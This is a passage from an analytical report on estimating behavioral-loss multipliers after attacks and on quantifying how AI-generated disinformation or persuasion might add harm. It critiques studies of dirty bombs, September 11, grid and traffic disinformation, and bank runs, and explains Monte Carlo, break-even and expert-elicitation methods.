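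The result also depends heavily on how long the reaction lasts. In the year of the attack, behavioral effects cost $35 million, because buildings and workers can't be moved quickly. The economists assumed that the yearly loss would rise in a straight line to $3.05 billion after five years and fall to zero after ten. The ten-year total is $15.35 billion, which is 8.09 times the resource loss of $1.90 billion, compared with 0.02 times for the first year alone.

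The total behavioral multiplier, as this report defines it, is 9.09. The 8.09 figure is lower because it leaves the resource loss out of the numerator. The working paper also reports a ratio of 10.96, which divides the behavioral loss by the $1.4 billion in lost sales alone.

### From 8 to 15 without a larger loss

The published version, *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2012), replaced some of these assumptions with survey answers. According to CREATE, the University of Southern California's center on the economics of terrorism, the researchers showed 625 people across the United States a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack. On average, respondents wanted 25% higher wages to return to work in the district, and 41% said that after six months they would still not consider shopping or dining there. The researchers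 converted these answers into wage premiums and price discounts, and continued to draw on property research.

CREATE's announcement puts the cost of the behavioral effects at 15 times that of the immediate damage. Burns, in *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, likewise gives about $15 of behavioral loss for every dollar lost to business interruption, deaths and injuries. The ratio is higher than in 2010 mainly because the initial cost fell from $1.9 billion to just over $1 billion. CREATE gives a total of nearly $16 billion, so the behavioral loss is about $15 billion, almost the same as in 2010. The higher ratio is therefore not evidence that the survey revealed a much more fearful public than the economists had assumed.

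It is odd that the behavioral loss stayed about the same when the wage premium had become 100 times as large. If losses in the 2010 model grew in proportion to the premium, that change alone would raise the yearly cost of higher wages from $41 million to about $4.1 billion, more than the entire behavioral loss in the peak year. Either other inputs must have changed in the opposite direction, or the model treated the survey answers differently.

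An earlier run of the Los Angeles model gave a much lower figure. *Public Response* (Burns, 2009) presented preliminary results in which required returns and wages rose by 3% and spending fell by 3%. Those changes added $1.55 of further loss to each dollar of direct loss. Within three years, the same project's estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.55 to 15.

The survey may also overstate what people would do. In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared hurricane evacuees with survey respondents who imagined a hurricane, and found that those who imagined it reacted more strongly. Most of the first survey's 625 respondents presumably had no job in downtown Los Angeles to return to, so their answers are weak evidence of what people who work there would accept.

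The comparison between scenarios is more reliable, because exaggeration probably affects both. Burns describes a second scenario, an earthquake that killed 195 people. Respondents were much more reluctant to visit or do business with Los Angeles after the dirty bomb than after the earthquake, although the death tolls were similar. This supports the claim that the type of event matters, but not any particular ratio.

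The ten-year horizon is harder to defend. In his 2009 presentation, Burns estimated that passengers' avoidance of London's trains after the 2005 bombings took 45 days to fall by half, and that Americans' avoidance of planes after September 11 took about 90. A reaction that halves every 90 days is below a millionth of its original size after five years, when the Los Angeles loss is supposed to peak. The stigma of contaminated land may last longer than fear of flying, and companies that have left may not return. But the model depends on a reaction that persists for years, and nobody has observed one after a dirty bomb.

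The model also covers only one county. An investor who avoids downtown Los Angeles may build in Phoenix instead, which is a much smaller loss to the country than to Los Angeles. The economists didn't model firms that keep working from branch offices or from home, although they expected such work to reduce the losses.

### Estimates of the losses from September 11

After September 11, 2001, researchers could study what people had actually done. Americans flew less for about two years, and economists disagree about how much that cost.

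Gordon, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *The Economic Impacts of a Terrorist Attack on the U.S. Commercial Aviation System*, used the drop in air travel after September 2001 to estimate that a hypothetical new attack on aviation would cost $214 billion to $421 billion. According to a 2005 draft by Gordon, the researchers assumed a seven-day shutdown of air travel. They then projected the earlier trend in passenger numbers past September 2001 and attributed the whole shortfall over the next two years to the attacks. They valued each lost domestic trip at $1,231, including hotels, meals and gifts, and added the resulting losses to suppliers and workers. In the draft, up to 95% of the loss came after the shutdown.

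Rose, Oladosu and colleagues (2009), in *The Economic Impacts of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, estimated business losses from the attack on the World Trade Center at slightly over $100 billion. They used a model that lets people and firms find substitutes, and allowed for a decline in air travel that had begun before the attacks. Gordon and colleagues assumed almost no substitution beyond extra spending on telecommunications. But a family that cancels a $1,231 trip may spend the money on a sofa, and the furniture store's gain then offsets part of the hotel's loss.

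The two figures also measure different things. Gordon and colleagues measured gross output, which counts a hotel's laundry service twice, once when the laundry sells it and again in the price of the room. Giesecke and colleagues convert the upper end, nearly $400 billion, to about $240 billion of GDP. That is still more than twice the estimate by Rose and colleagues.

Much of the remaining gap depends on what would have happened without the attacks, because the United States was already in a recession. Rose and Blomberg list a later estimate from Gordon's team that runs from zero, if the recession caused all the losses, to $549 billion, if the attacks did. Most other estimates are between about $35 billion and $109 billion. The period measured also matters. Werling and Horst (2009), in *Macroeconomic and Industry Impacts of 9/11*, put the net effect over six years at only about 0.3% of one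 year's GDP.

In Rose and Blomberg's breakdown of the estimate by Rose and colleagues, business interruption around the World Trade Center cost $12 billion directly and $14 billion indirectly, and reduced flying and tourism cost $50 billion directly and $60 billion indirectly. Reduced flying and tourism account for 81% of the sum, which matches Rose and Blomberg's statement that they caused more than 80% of the loss. But the four figures add up to $136 billion, while their table gives a total of $109 billion, so the share is best treated as approximate.

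Even with these figures, the multiplier is uncertain. If we count only direct losses, the total of $62 billion is 5.2 times the $12 billion lost around the site. But the $12 billion reflects the firms' rapid relocation, which was also a reaction to the attack. If direct harm means damage before anyone reacts, the denominator should be the $43 billion that the firms stood to lose, and the multiplier is 1.4. Neither calculation includes the deaths or the roughly $23 billion in property damage.

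### Extra deaths on the roads

Some people who avoided planes drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that 1,595 more Americans than expected died on the roads in the 12 months after September 2001. His baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, raised slightly because the first eight months of 2001 had been a little worse than average. The 12 months after September had 1,505 more fatal crashes than that baseline, with about 1.06 deaths per crash.

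The timing supports Gigerenzer's explanation. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people drive long distances, was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year before, compared with growth of about 1% earlier in the year. Both traffic and fatal crashes returned to normal after about a year. Gigerenzer cautions that a study of this kind can't rule out every other cause.

Economists who adjusted for weather, road conditions and long-term trends attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks. That total is about 1.4 times Gigerenzer's, but the two analyses differ more on when people died. The economists' model implies 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, or about 980 over three months, while Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 for those three months. The increase in driving explains only a little over half of the economists' monthly figure. Stress may have made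 people drive worse, and some travelers may have chosen to drive because new security checks had slowed air travel, not because they were afraid.

Gigerenzer notes that his estimate of 1,595 deaths is six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes, 256. This comparison suits his argument, since those passengers' fate was what the drivers were trying to avoid. It would be a misleading basis for a damage multiplier, because the attacks killed some 3,000 people in all. Adding the 1,595 deaths gives a multiplier of about 1.5 if the starting figure is 3,000, and 7.2 if it is 256.

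Similar fear had a different result in Spain. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but highway traffic and fatal crashes also decreased. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain the difference. A damage function therefore has to include both how many people avoid a train or plane and what they do instead.

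### What to count as harm

Deaths, dollars and lost hours can't go into one ratio unless the analyst puts a price on lives and time. The Los Angeles study did this implicitly by counting the 180 deaths as $7.5 million in lost labor, about one year's wages for those who had jobs. If each death instead counted as $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh the cost of safety rules, the deaths would add $1.8 billion to the initial loss and lower the ratio of behavioral to initial loss from 8.1 to 4.2. Separate ratios for deaths and money avoid this problem, and they can differ widely for the same attack.

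A small denominator can make almost any reaction look very large. In the Los Angeles study, nearly all of the initial loss came from the 30-day closure, which officials would order. If the closure counts as a reaction and only the deaths and injuries as direct harm, the denominator falls to $27 million and the total behavioral multiplier rises from 9 to about 640, although the scenario and the total loss are the same.

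Some of the behavior in the numerator also protects people. Closing a contaminated district costs money but reduces exposure to radiation, and people who stay away from a site that later proves unsafe avoid injury. A model that measures only lost output counts this caution as damage. The same problem arises with evacuations, because their costs are easier to record than the deaths they prevent.

The amount of money moved in a crisis is not the same as the amount lost. In the bank run example based on Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank with $100 in deposits pays out $22 early in the good outcome and $100 in a run. Depositors withdraw an additional $78 in the run, but as a group they end up with $100 instead of $139, so they lose $39. They lose it because the bank has to cash in its investments early. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, but that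 money still belonged to them afterward, so an estimate that counted it all as damage would be far too high.

None of these studies varied what people heard from an attacker. The Los Angeles survey showed everyone news of the attack, and Americans in 2001 reacted to real events, news coverage, government warnings and airport closures all at once. The multipliers compare a reaction with no reaction, so they reflect B, the acts that would occur anyway, and leave out A, the acts that AI persuasion adds. If an AI campaign increased the behavioral loss in Los Angeles by 5%, it would add about $770 million to a total of $17.2 billion. The AI-attributable multiplier would be 1.04, compared with a total behavioral multiplier of 9. The 5% is invented, and the dirty-bomb and September 11 research doesn't indicate whether the true figure would be higher or lower.

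## Published estimates that run the whole chain

At least four published estimates run from a false message to its effects on a city or a banking system. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2019) simulates blackouts in London after a fake offer of cheap evening electricity. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2020), by much the same team, simulates congestion in Chicago after false traffic alerts. In 2025, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, estimated how much money AI-generated rumors could move out of banks, and Tech Monitor reported their main figures. In *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2024), Kazinnik had a language model answer survey questions about a bank run, and later compared its answers with people's.

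In the first three studies, direct harm is zero, so the total behavioral multiplier is undefined. These studies examine whether false messages alone could cause harm, not how much they would worsen a real attack. Kazinnik's scenario does include a real event, a run on another bank. Someone assessing a real attack would still need the same links, and the table shows each study's sources for them.

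| Link | Raman and colleagues | Waniek and colleagues | Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper | Kazinnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through rate | Survey ratings, converted to probabilities | Assumed | Survey answers, discounted by about a third | Model's answers, corrected with a human survey |
| Exposure | Assumed, 10% to 30% of residents | Not separated from follow-through | One reader per advertisement | Everyone sees the panic post |
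| Spread | Simulated from survey answers about forwarding | In the survey, but not in the simulation | Multiplies the total by about 3.2 | Simulated, with an assumed strength of peer influence |
| Damage function | Simulated grid; share of residents without power | Simulated streets; change in travel time | Average balance per person; money moved, not lost | Share of simulated depositors who withdraw |
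| Counterfactual | Same grid, no message | Same traffic, no alert | None reported | Same panic post, different reassurance |
| Validation | None for behavior | Ordinary travel times only | None reported | Hypothetical choices by 1,200 people |

### Ratings treated as probabilities

Raman and colleagues recruited 5,124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to shift their electricity use into the discounted hours, and how likely they were to forward the offer. The researchers divided each rating by ten and treated the result as a probability, so someone who answered 5 had a 50% chance of acting. They assigned these probabilities to the people in a simulated social network of one million, sent the offer to 20% of them and let it spread for six hours. Depending on the model of spread, between 11% and 30%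 of the whole population shifted their electricity use, which left between 7.3% and 100% of residents without power.

In the published version, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) accept that people may overstate what they would do, but argue that those who give higher ratings are probably more likely to act. That is reasonable, but it only supports ranking the participants by how likely they are to act. Dividing every rating by 1,000 instead of 10 would keep the same ranking and make the probabilities 100 times lower.

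The published version also uses two conversions that are more cautious because they square or cube the probability. Someone who answered 5 then has a 25% or 12.5% chance of acting. But someone who answered 10 is certain to act under all three conversions, so none of them corrects for people who say they would definitely do something and then don't.

Raman and colleagues also limited spread to one round of forwarding, because an earlier analysis of a billion online cascades had found that the vast majority go no further. These changes should have lowered the estimate considerably. However, their main example now assumes that 30% of residents initially receive the offer, where the earlier one assumed 20%, and it also assumes fewer electric cars. Follow-through ranges from 9.4% to 26.8%, and the blackout affects between 5.6% and 100% of residents, almost the same range as before.

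Even at the bottom of that range, about 31 people act for every 100 who first receive the offer. The chatbots in the two vaccination trials led at most about 5 more people in every 100 to act. Running a washing machine at a different hour takes less effort than getting vaccinated, so the rate for electricity could well be higher. But if only 2 in 100 recipients acted, follow-through would be 0.6% of residents, about a sixteenth of the lowest rate in the example.

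### The grid's spare capacity

The estimate depends as much on assumptions about the grid as on assumptions about people. Detailed data on London's network are not public, so Raman and colleagues modelled it by laying power lines along the roads on a public map. In their main simulations, a line shuts down if its peak demand rises by more than 10%, cutting off every home further along it.

With this 10% limit and a follow-through rate of 17%, 35.4% of residents lost power. When the researchers let the lines carry 15% more than their normal peak, the share fell to 5.9%, and at 20% it fell to 1.4%. Lowering follow-through to 11% while keeping the 10% limit had a similar effect to raising the limit to 15%, cutting the share to 7.3%. Not knowing whether the lines can carry an extra 10% or 15% therefore makes the estimate about as uncertain as not knowing whether 17% or 11% of residents would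 act.

Assumptions about grid upgrades can affect the estimated damage more than persuasion does. Charging an electric car is one of the largest uses of power that a household can easily postpone, and the researchers assumed that the grid would grow as more people bought electric cars. They also considered how 2025 would differ if upgrades came late or early. With no upgrades since 2020, a follow-through rate of 5% would black out the entire city. If the grid could already support the number of electric cars expected in 2030, even a rate of 100% would cut off fewer than 20% of residents.

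The simulation leaves out offices and factories and assumes the electricity company does nothing to prevent the blackout. Raman and colleagues reply that a company forced to disconnect some customers would probably start with homes, the customers they study. That may be true, but a controlled outage of an hour does much less harm than an uncontrolled one of unknown length. The study reports how many residents lose power but not how long the outage lasts or how much damage it does, so an assessor would still have to convert its result into dollars or injuries.

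### False traffic alerts

Waniek and colleagues asked 3,301 people how likely they would be to act on a false report of an accident. The share answering 6 or higher was 89% for taking another route and 55% for forwarding the alert. The published version (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021) added two surveys of 1,000 people each, in which the share was 97% for a road-closure sign and 50% for a fake store sale. People's stated willingness depends on the act, so a rate from one scenario can't be assumed to hold for another.

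People may overstate their willingness, so the researchers ran the simulation with a range of assumed follow-through rates instead of converting the ratings into probabilities. This is safer than dividing the ratings by ten, but it means the surveys don't determine the results, and an assessor has to decide which rate is realistic.

The assumed rate is the share of all drivers in the city who obey the alert, so it depends on both how many receive it and how many of those obey it. If an alert reached 10% of drivers and 89% of those obeyed it, the rate would be 8.9%. The delays that Waniek and colleagues describe for false alerts begin at a rate of 25%.

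As in the grid simulation, harm rises faster than the number of people who act. At a rate of 25%, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer than normal. Tripling the rate to 75% multiplied that number by 27, to about 29,300, which was still less than 0.6% of the more than five million trips simulated. At a rate of 50%, 9.3% of drivers lost time but 7.3% saved time, because closing a few streets can speed up traffic elsewhere.

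These results are much milder than a citywide blackout, even though people's stated willingness to act was high, mainly because the damage function is different. A power line that shuts down cuts power to every home beyond it, whereas most drivers can take another street. An assessor who applied the power study's ratio of damage to follow-through to a traffic scenario would greatly overestimate the harm.

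Waniek and colleagues checked part of their model against real data. The average simulated trip took 22.6 minutes, compared with 23.2 minutes in a national survey of American drivers. But this check covers an ordinary day, not the response to a false alert. The model's longest delays are probably too long, because simulated drivers take the shortest route whatever the traffic, while real drivers often turn off when they see a jam.

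### Ten pounds of advertising and a million pounds of deposits

Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper showed AI-generated rumors about banks to 500 UK residents. Afterward, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, a total of 60.8%. The firms estimated that every £10 spent on social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

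Tech Monitor reported enough figures to reconstruct most of the arithmetic. The firms projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw money. They multiplied 405 by the average UK account balance, £8,267, to get £3.3 million, then raised the total to £10.7 million to allow for people sharing the rumors.

The figure of 405 is discounted, since 60.8% of 1,000 is 608. The firms' rule for the discount isn't clear, because two-thirds of 608 is 405, but counting 80% of the "extremely likely" group and half of the "somewhat likely" group gives the same result. Either way, the calculation assumes that a different person reads each advertisement and that everyone who acts moves an entire average balance.

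The allowance for sharing multiplies the total by 3.2, which corresponds to a follow-on rate, R, of about 0.69 if imitation can continue indefinitely. The allowance presumably comes from the survey. Roughly 80% of participants said they were likely to share the rumors, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025), but nobody measured whether they would.

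Neither account gives the price of the advertisements. At the $50 per thousand views that Chen and colleagues assumed, £10 buys about 250 views. If 40.5% of viewers act, 101 people together move about £840,000, which is close to the claimed £1 million before any sharing. The claim therefore depends on the follow-through rate rather than on unusually cheap advertising.

If 10% of viewers moved their money, £10 of advertising would move about £207,000. A much lower rate is also possible. In the control group of the Chinese vaccination trial, the number of parents willing to act was nearly 40 times the number who did. The same ratio would reduce 60.8% to 1.6%, and £10 would move the balances of four people, or £33,000. If only a quarter of viewers also read the advertisement, one person would move £8,267, about a hundredth of the original result.

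Transferring money in a banking app is easier than arranging a vaccination, so the last two figures may be too low. But the survey gives no reason to prefer £840,000. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because the sampling error on 60.8% is only about 4 percentage points either way.

Election research also suggests a low figure. Chen and colleagues consulted experts whose median answer implies that every $7 of advertising persuades one voter. At that rate, £10 would change fewer than two people's minds about a policy, whereas in the bank estimate it leads 101 people to move their savings.

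The published accounts also mention no control group, so some of the 60.8% might have said they were likely to move their money even if they had seen no rumor. Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues used a better design in *Keep Calm and Bank On*, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They gave some American households information about the collapse, and these households became more likely to say they would withdraw deposits. Households said they would mostly put the money in other banks or hold it as cash, and spend little of it.

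The £1 million is also money moved rather than lost. Serious harm would require enough customers of the same bank to withdraw at once. At a bank with £10 billion in deposits, about 300,000 people with average balances would have to withdraw their money to remove a quarter of deposits, the share Silicon Valley Bank lost in a day. A survey of 500 members of the public is weak evidence of what very large depositors, like those behind the runs of March 2023, would do.

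### Language models as survey respondents

For her 2024 working paper, Kazinnik gave a language model the demographic characteristics of an invented person, described a bank run and asked how it would respond. She repeated this for many invented people. The pattern of withdrawals across demographic groups agreed with earlier research. For the later version in *Management Science*, she also compared the model's answers with real people's.

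According to the study's online appendix, 1,200 Americans took that survey in March 2025. They read about a run on a local bank that wasn't theirs, saw an alarming post about US banks and imagined having some uninsured deposits. One group saw nothing more. Each of the others received one follow-up, such as a reassuring email from the bank, a headline about a statement by the Federal Reserve's chairman or an unrelated weather headline. Everyone then answered whether they planned to withdraw their money. Kazinnik used the human answers to correct the model's, and put the corrected withdrawal rates into a simulation of how a run spreads.

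This human check is better than anything in the other three studies, but it doesn't measure Δp. All eight groups saw the alarming post, so comparing them shows how much reassurance helps, not how many withdrawals the post causes. The groups were also small, with about 150 people in each. Assuming that close to half of participants chose to withdraw, a difference between two groups had to be about 16 percentage points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

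Some kinds of respondents the model invented had almost no counterparts in the human sample. A quarter of the invented respondents had not finished high school, compared with 12% of the US population and 1% of the human sample. That 1% is about 12 people, or one or two in each group. Researchers can reweight a survey to match the population, but 12 people are too few to show whether the model answers correctly for a quarter of its respondents.

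The human answers were hypothetical, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce people's tendency to overstate what they would do. Researchers would have to compare the synthetic respondents' answers with bank records to find out whether those answers predict withdrawals.

A contagion model also has to match how much people's answers vary, not just the average answer. Rajan and Ruaño's simulated depositors varied less in their choices than people did. Kazinnik's appendix hints slightly at the same problem. Three of the eight sample explanations that Gemma, the Google model she used, gave for withdrawing include the sentence "That tweet scared me," which appears in none of the human samples. Such examples prove little, but less variety could completely change the outcome of a bank run, as a slightly narrower spread of thresholds did in Granovetter's riot example.

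The type of AI system can also affect the results. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Language models and programs that learn by trial and error produced systematically different results. The simulated investors represented AI systems rather than people, but the finding is a reason for caution about using a single model to represent the public.

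The simulation of how a run spreads adds further assumptions. It has 600 depositors with an average of eight neighbors each. Every depositor has a belief between 0 and 1, which rises as neighbors withdraw, and a personal threshold for withdrawing, which averages 0.56. The strength of neighbors' influence is set at 1.0. At that strength, a depositor with a belief of 0.5, an average threshold and no other information withdraws after a round in which two of her eight neighbors have withdrawn. At a strength of 0.5, it would take four.

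The appendix cites no data for the value of 1.0. One group in the human survey imagined meeting a friend who had already withdrawn money from the same bank, which is the closest any of the four studies comes to measuring the follow-on rate. This group's answers affect the simulation but don't change the strength of influence between neighbors.

Synthetic respondents are most useful for cheap preliminary work. A bank could try hundreds of reassuring statements on a model and test only the most promising ones on people. Kazinnik used her synthetic respondents this way, within the range of messages she had checked against human answers, and found that direct, personal and strongly reassuring messages from the bank substantially reduced the intention to withdraw. For a new kind of crisis, an assessor may have no human answers to correct the model with, and then could not tell how wrong it is.

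### AI authorship and the act itself

None of the four studies compares AI-written messages with human-written ones, so none can provide an AI-attributable multiplier. The power and traffic studies predate ChatGPT and don't involve AI persuasion. Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper used AI-generated rumors and argue in a report quoted by Cyprus Mail that AI makes disinformation "easier, cheaper, quicker and more effective". Their poll could have tested whether AI makes it more effective by showing some participants rumors written by a person, but the published accounts mention no such group. In Kazinnik's study, the AI system simulates depositors rather than the attacker, and the groups in the human survey saw different reassurances but the same alarming post.

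The studies don't observe the act either. Each follow-through rate is an assumption or begins with someone's answer to a hypothetical question. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the British bank study as a "hazard" rather than an incident because no run had occurred.

Both infrastructure teams considered field experiments with false messages. Waniek and colleagues point to the ethical and safety problems of misleading large numbers of drivers. Raman and colleagues note that monitoring electricity use might show who acted, but not who forwarded the message.

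True messages would avoid the ethical problem. An electricity company could offer a real discount to randomly chosen customers when the grid has capacity to spare, then compare their meter readings with those of customers who got no offer. Because people have good reason to trust their own supplier, the response rate would probably be an upper limit for the same offer from a stranger. If 4 in 100 customers shifted their electricity use, an assessor could reject the whole range in the London example, which requires at least 31 of every 100 people who receive the offer to act on it.

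## Combining the quantities into an estimate with a range

No published study covers every step from message to harm, so the numbers in the example below are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions.

A cyberattack stops fuel deliveries to a region with 1 million drivers. On an ordinary day, 10% of them refuel. Another 4% go to refuel when they hear about the outage, and the stations can serve 15%. That leaves spare capacity for 1%, or 10,000 drivers. The direct harm is $10 million, and each percentage point of demand above capacity adds $2 million. The attacker also runs a persuasion campaign using AI, and would not have run one without it. For simplicity, everyone who pays attention does so in time, and the crisis modifier, c, is 1.

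| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers reached | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those who pay attention | 10% | 50% |
| Effect on attentive drivers | 2 points | 10 points |
| Follow-on rate, R | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Extra drivers before imitation | 400 | 25,000 |
| Extra drivers after imitation | 800 (0.08%) | 125,000 (12.5%) |
| Total demand | 14.08% | 26.5% |
| Demand above capacity | None | 11.5 points |
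| Total harm | $10 million | $33 million |
| AI-attributable multiplier | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The campaign does no damage in the low case and more than triples the harm in the high case. Each factor differs by at most fivefold between the columns, but the number of extra drivers differs 156-fold.

The high case also combines values that rarely go together. A 10-point effect usually takes a long conversation, but an audience of 250,000 attentive drivers is more plausible for a short post.

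### How the errors combine

Multiplying all the low values together, and all the high values together, gives the widest possible range. If the errors are unrelated, that range is too wide, because an assessor who overestimates one factor will often underestimate another.

The full chain has six uncertain factors before damage: the three shares that make up effective exposure, the laboratory effect Δp, the crisis modifier c, and the imitation factor 1 / (1 − R). Suppose each could be three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent. When the factors are multiplied, their errors add on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of the sum grows with the square root of the number of errors. The combined error on that scale is therefore √6, or about 2.45, times the error in one factor. Three to the power 2.45 is about 15, so the product could be about 15 times too high or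 too low. A best estimate of 1,000 extra drivers would have a range from about 70 to 15,000.

This result holds only if the factors are independent. If every pair of factors has the same correlation, ρ, the exponent becomes √(6 × (1 + 5ρ)).

| Correlation between each pair of factors | Uncertainty in the product, either way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15-fold |
| 0.2 | 45-fold |
| 0.5 | About 150-fold |
| 1 | 729-fold |

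In a crisis, fear may raise several of the factors together. Audience size and persuasive effect tend to move in opposite directions, which narrows the range.

Analysts usually combine uncertain factors with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. In the fuel example, suppose each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% chance of falling between its low and high values. The middle result is 1 point of extra demand, which exactly uses up the spare capacity. If the factors are independent, 90% of results fall between 0.27 and 3.7 points, and about 1 in 1,300 is at least as bad as the high case. If the factors rise and fall together, 1 in 20 is at least that bad.

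### What an average leaves out

If the factors are independent, half of the results in the fuel example involve no shortage, so the median added harm is zero. The mean is $1.2 million because the other half includes some severe shortages, and the added harm is at least $5.4 million in 5% of results. If the factors move together, the median is still zero, but the mean rises to about $5 million and the added harm is at least $23 million in the worst 5% of results. Reporting only the median would miss all of the harm, while reporting only the mean would hide the even chance of no harm and the small chance of a great deal of it.

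The gap between median and mean grows with the uncertainty. If six independent factors each have a 90% range of threefold either way, the mean is almost four times the median, and the worst 5% of outcomes contribute about half of the mean.

Multiplying single best guesses can mislead, as an example from astronomy shows. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, some of them almost unknown. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a simplified version with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of being inhabited. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 inhabited stars on average, and practically no chance of being empty. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the factors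 at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, although the mean number of inhabited stars was still 100.

They also recombined the values that earlier researchers had proposed for each factor in the real equation. The resulting estimates had a median of 100 civilizations and a mean of 53 million. The uncertainties in persuasion estimates are smaller, but the same reasoning applies. A mean of 10,000 extra drivers could describe a campaign that reliably persuades about 10,000, or one that usually persuades almost nobody and occasionally starts a panic.

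### Running the chain backward

An assessor who can't estimate a factor can still use *break-even analysis* to calculate how large it would have to be to cause a crisis. In the low case, 2% of drivers see the campaign and pay attention, and imitation doubles the number who refuel early. To use up the one point of spare capacity, the campaign would have to raise early refueling among attentive drivers by 25 percentage points.

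The largest effect in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was 23.7 points, from a strategy that let the model freely combine seven persuasion techniques. This comparison favors the attacker, so the margin is less thin than it looks. The paid participants were doing something easy, and the effect would also be smaller at the drivers' baseline rate. If 20% of the control group signed, as assumed earlier, the same odds ratio would add about 20 points among drivers, 14% of whom refuel anyway.

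The same calculation works for the other quantities, changing one at a time.

| Quantity | Value in the low case | Value at which the stations reach capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers reached | 20% | Impossible (250%) |
| Share who pay attention | 10% | Impossible (125%) |
| Effect on attentive drivers | 2 points | 25 points |
| Follow-on rate, R | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Extra demand from the news alone | 4% | 4.92% |
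| Station capacity | 15% | 14.08% |

The last two rows have by far the smallest margins, and neither involves AI. Even if the news alone had already filled the stations, the low-case campaign would add only 0.08 points of demand, which would cost $160,000, for a multiplier of 1.016. So in the low case, an error about the fuel system could change whether there is a shortage, but it couldn't make the AI campaign an important cause of the damage.

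Break-even statements like these are often easier to defend than a forecast. To forecast the damage, an assessor needs a value for the effect of an AI campaign on frightened drivers, which nobody has measured or could ethically measure. To use the break-even statement, the assessor only has to judge whether that effect is likely to exceed 25 points. Critics can also see which inputs they dispute and change them. For example, someone who thinks the campaign would reach more people can enter a higher figure and recalculate the threshold.

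US agencies use break-even analysis when they can't measure what a rule would achieve. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes White House guidance that agencies should ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before a rule stopped being worthwhile. RAND used the method for a proposed rule on identity documents at US land borders, because the data on the benefits of counterterrorism rules were too poor to compare with costs in the ordinary way. In homeland security, analysts calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a measure's expected benefits would cover its cost, according to a government definition reprinted in the IADC Lexicon.

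The law professor Daniel Farber criticizes this method in *Breaking Bad?* (2014). He doubts that people who can't estimate a quantity will be much better at setting limits on it, though he agrees that it is easier to say a risk lies between 10% and 20% than to say it is 15%. He lists disasters that officials had failed to consider plausible, including the use of passenger jets as weapons. He also warns against deciding only by whether harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, since a small chance of exceeding it by a wide margin may matter more.

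A break-even figure also depends on the values of the other factors. In the high case, an effect of 0.8 points would be enough to fill the stations. Publishing the 25-point threshold without saying that it assumes 2% effective exposure and an R of 0.5 would falsely reassure readers.

### Asking experts

Where no data exist, risk analysts often ask experts for estimates, using procedures designed to limit overconfidence and group pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this method, called *structured expert elicitation*, to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this example in arguing for applying the method to AI.

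SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has developed the most detailed version for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as test scores, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers.

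The expert step follows the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the analysts combine the revised answers. For a fuel panic, an analyst could ask, "If a model adds 5 points to petition signing compared with the best human-written message, how many points would it add to early refueling among attentive drivers?"

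In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

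The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI figure the researchers had supplied, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. An assessor should expect similar trouble with persuasion, because the experts Chen and colleagues consulted disagreed by a factor of 60 about how much of a survey effect carries over to a real campaign.

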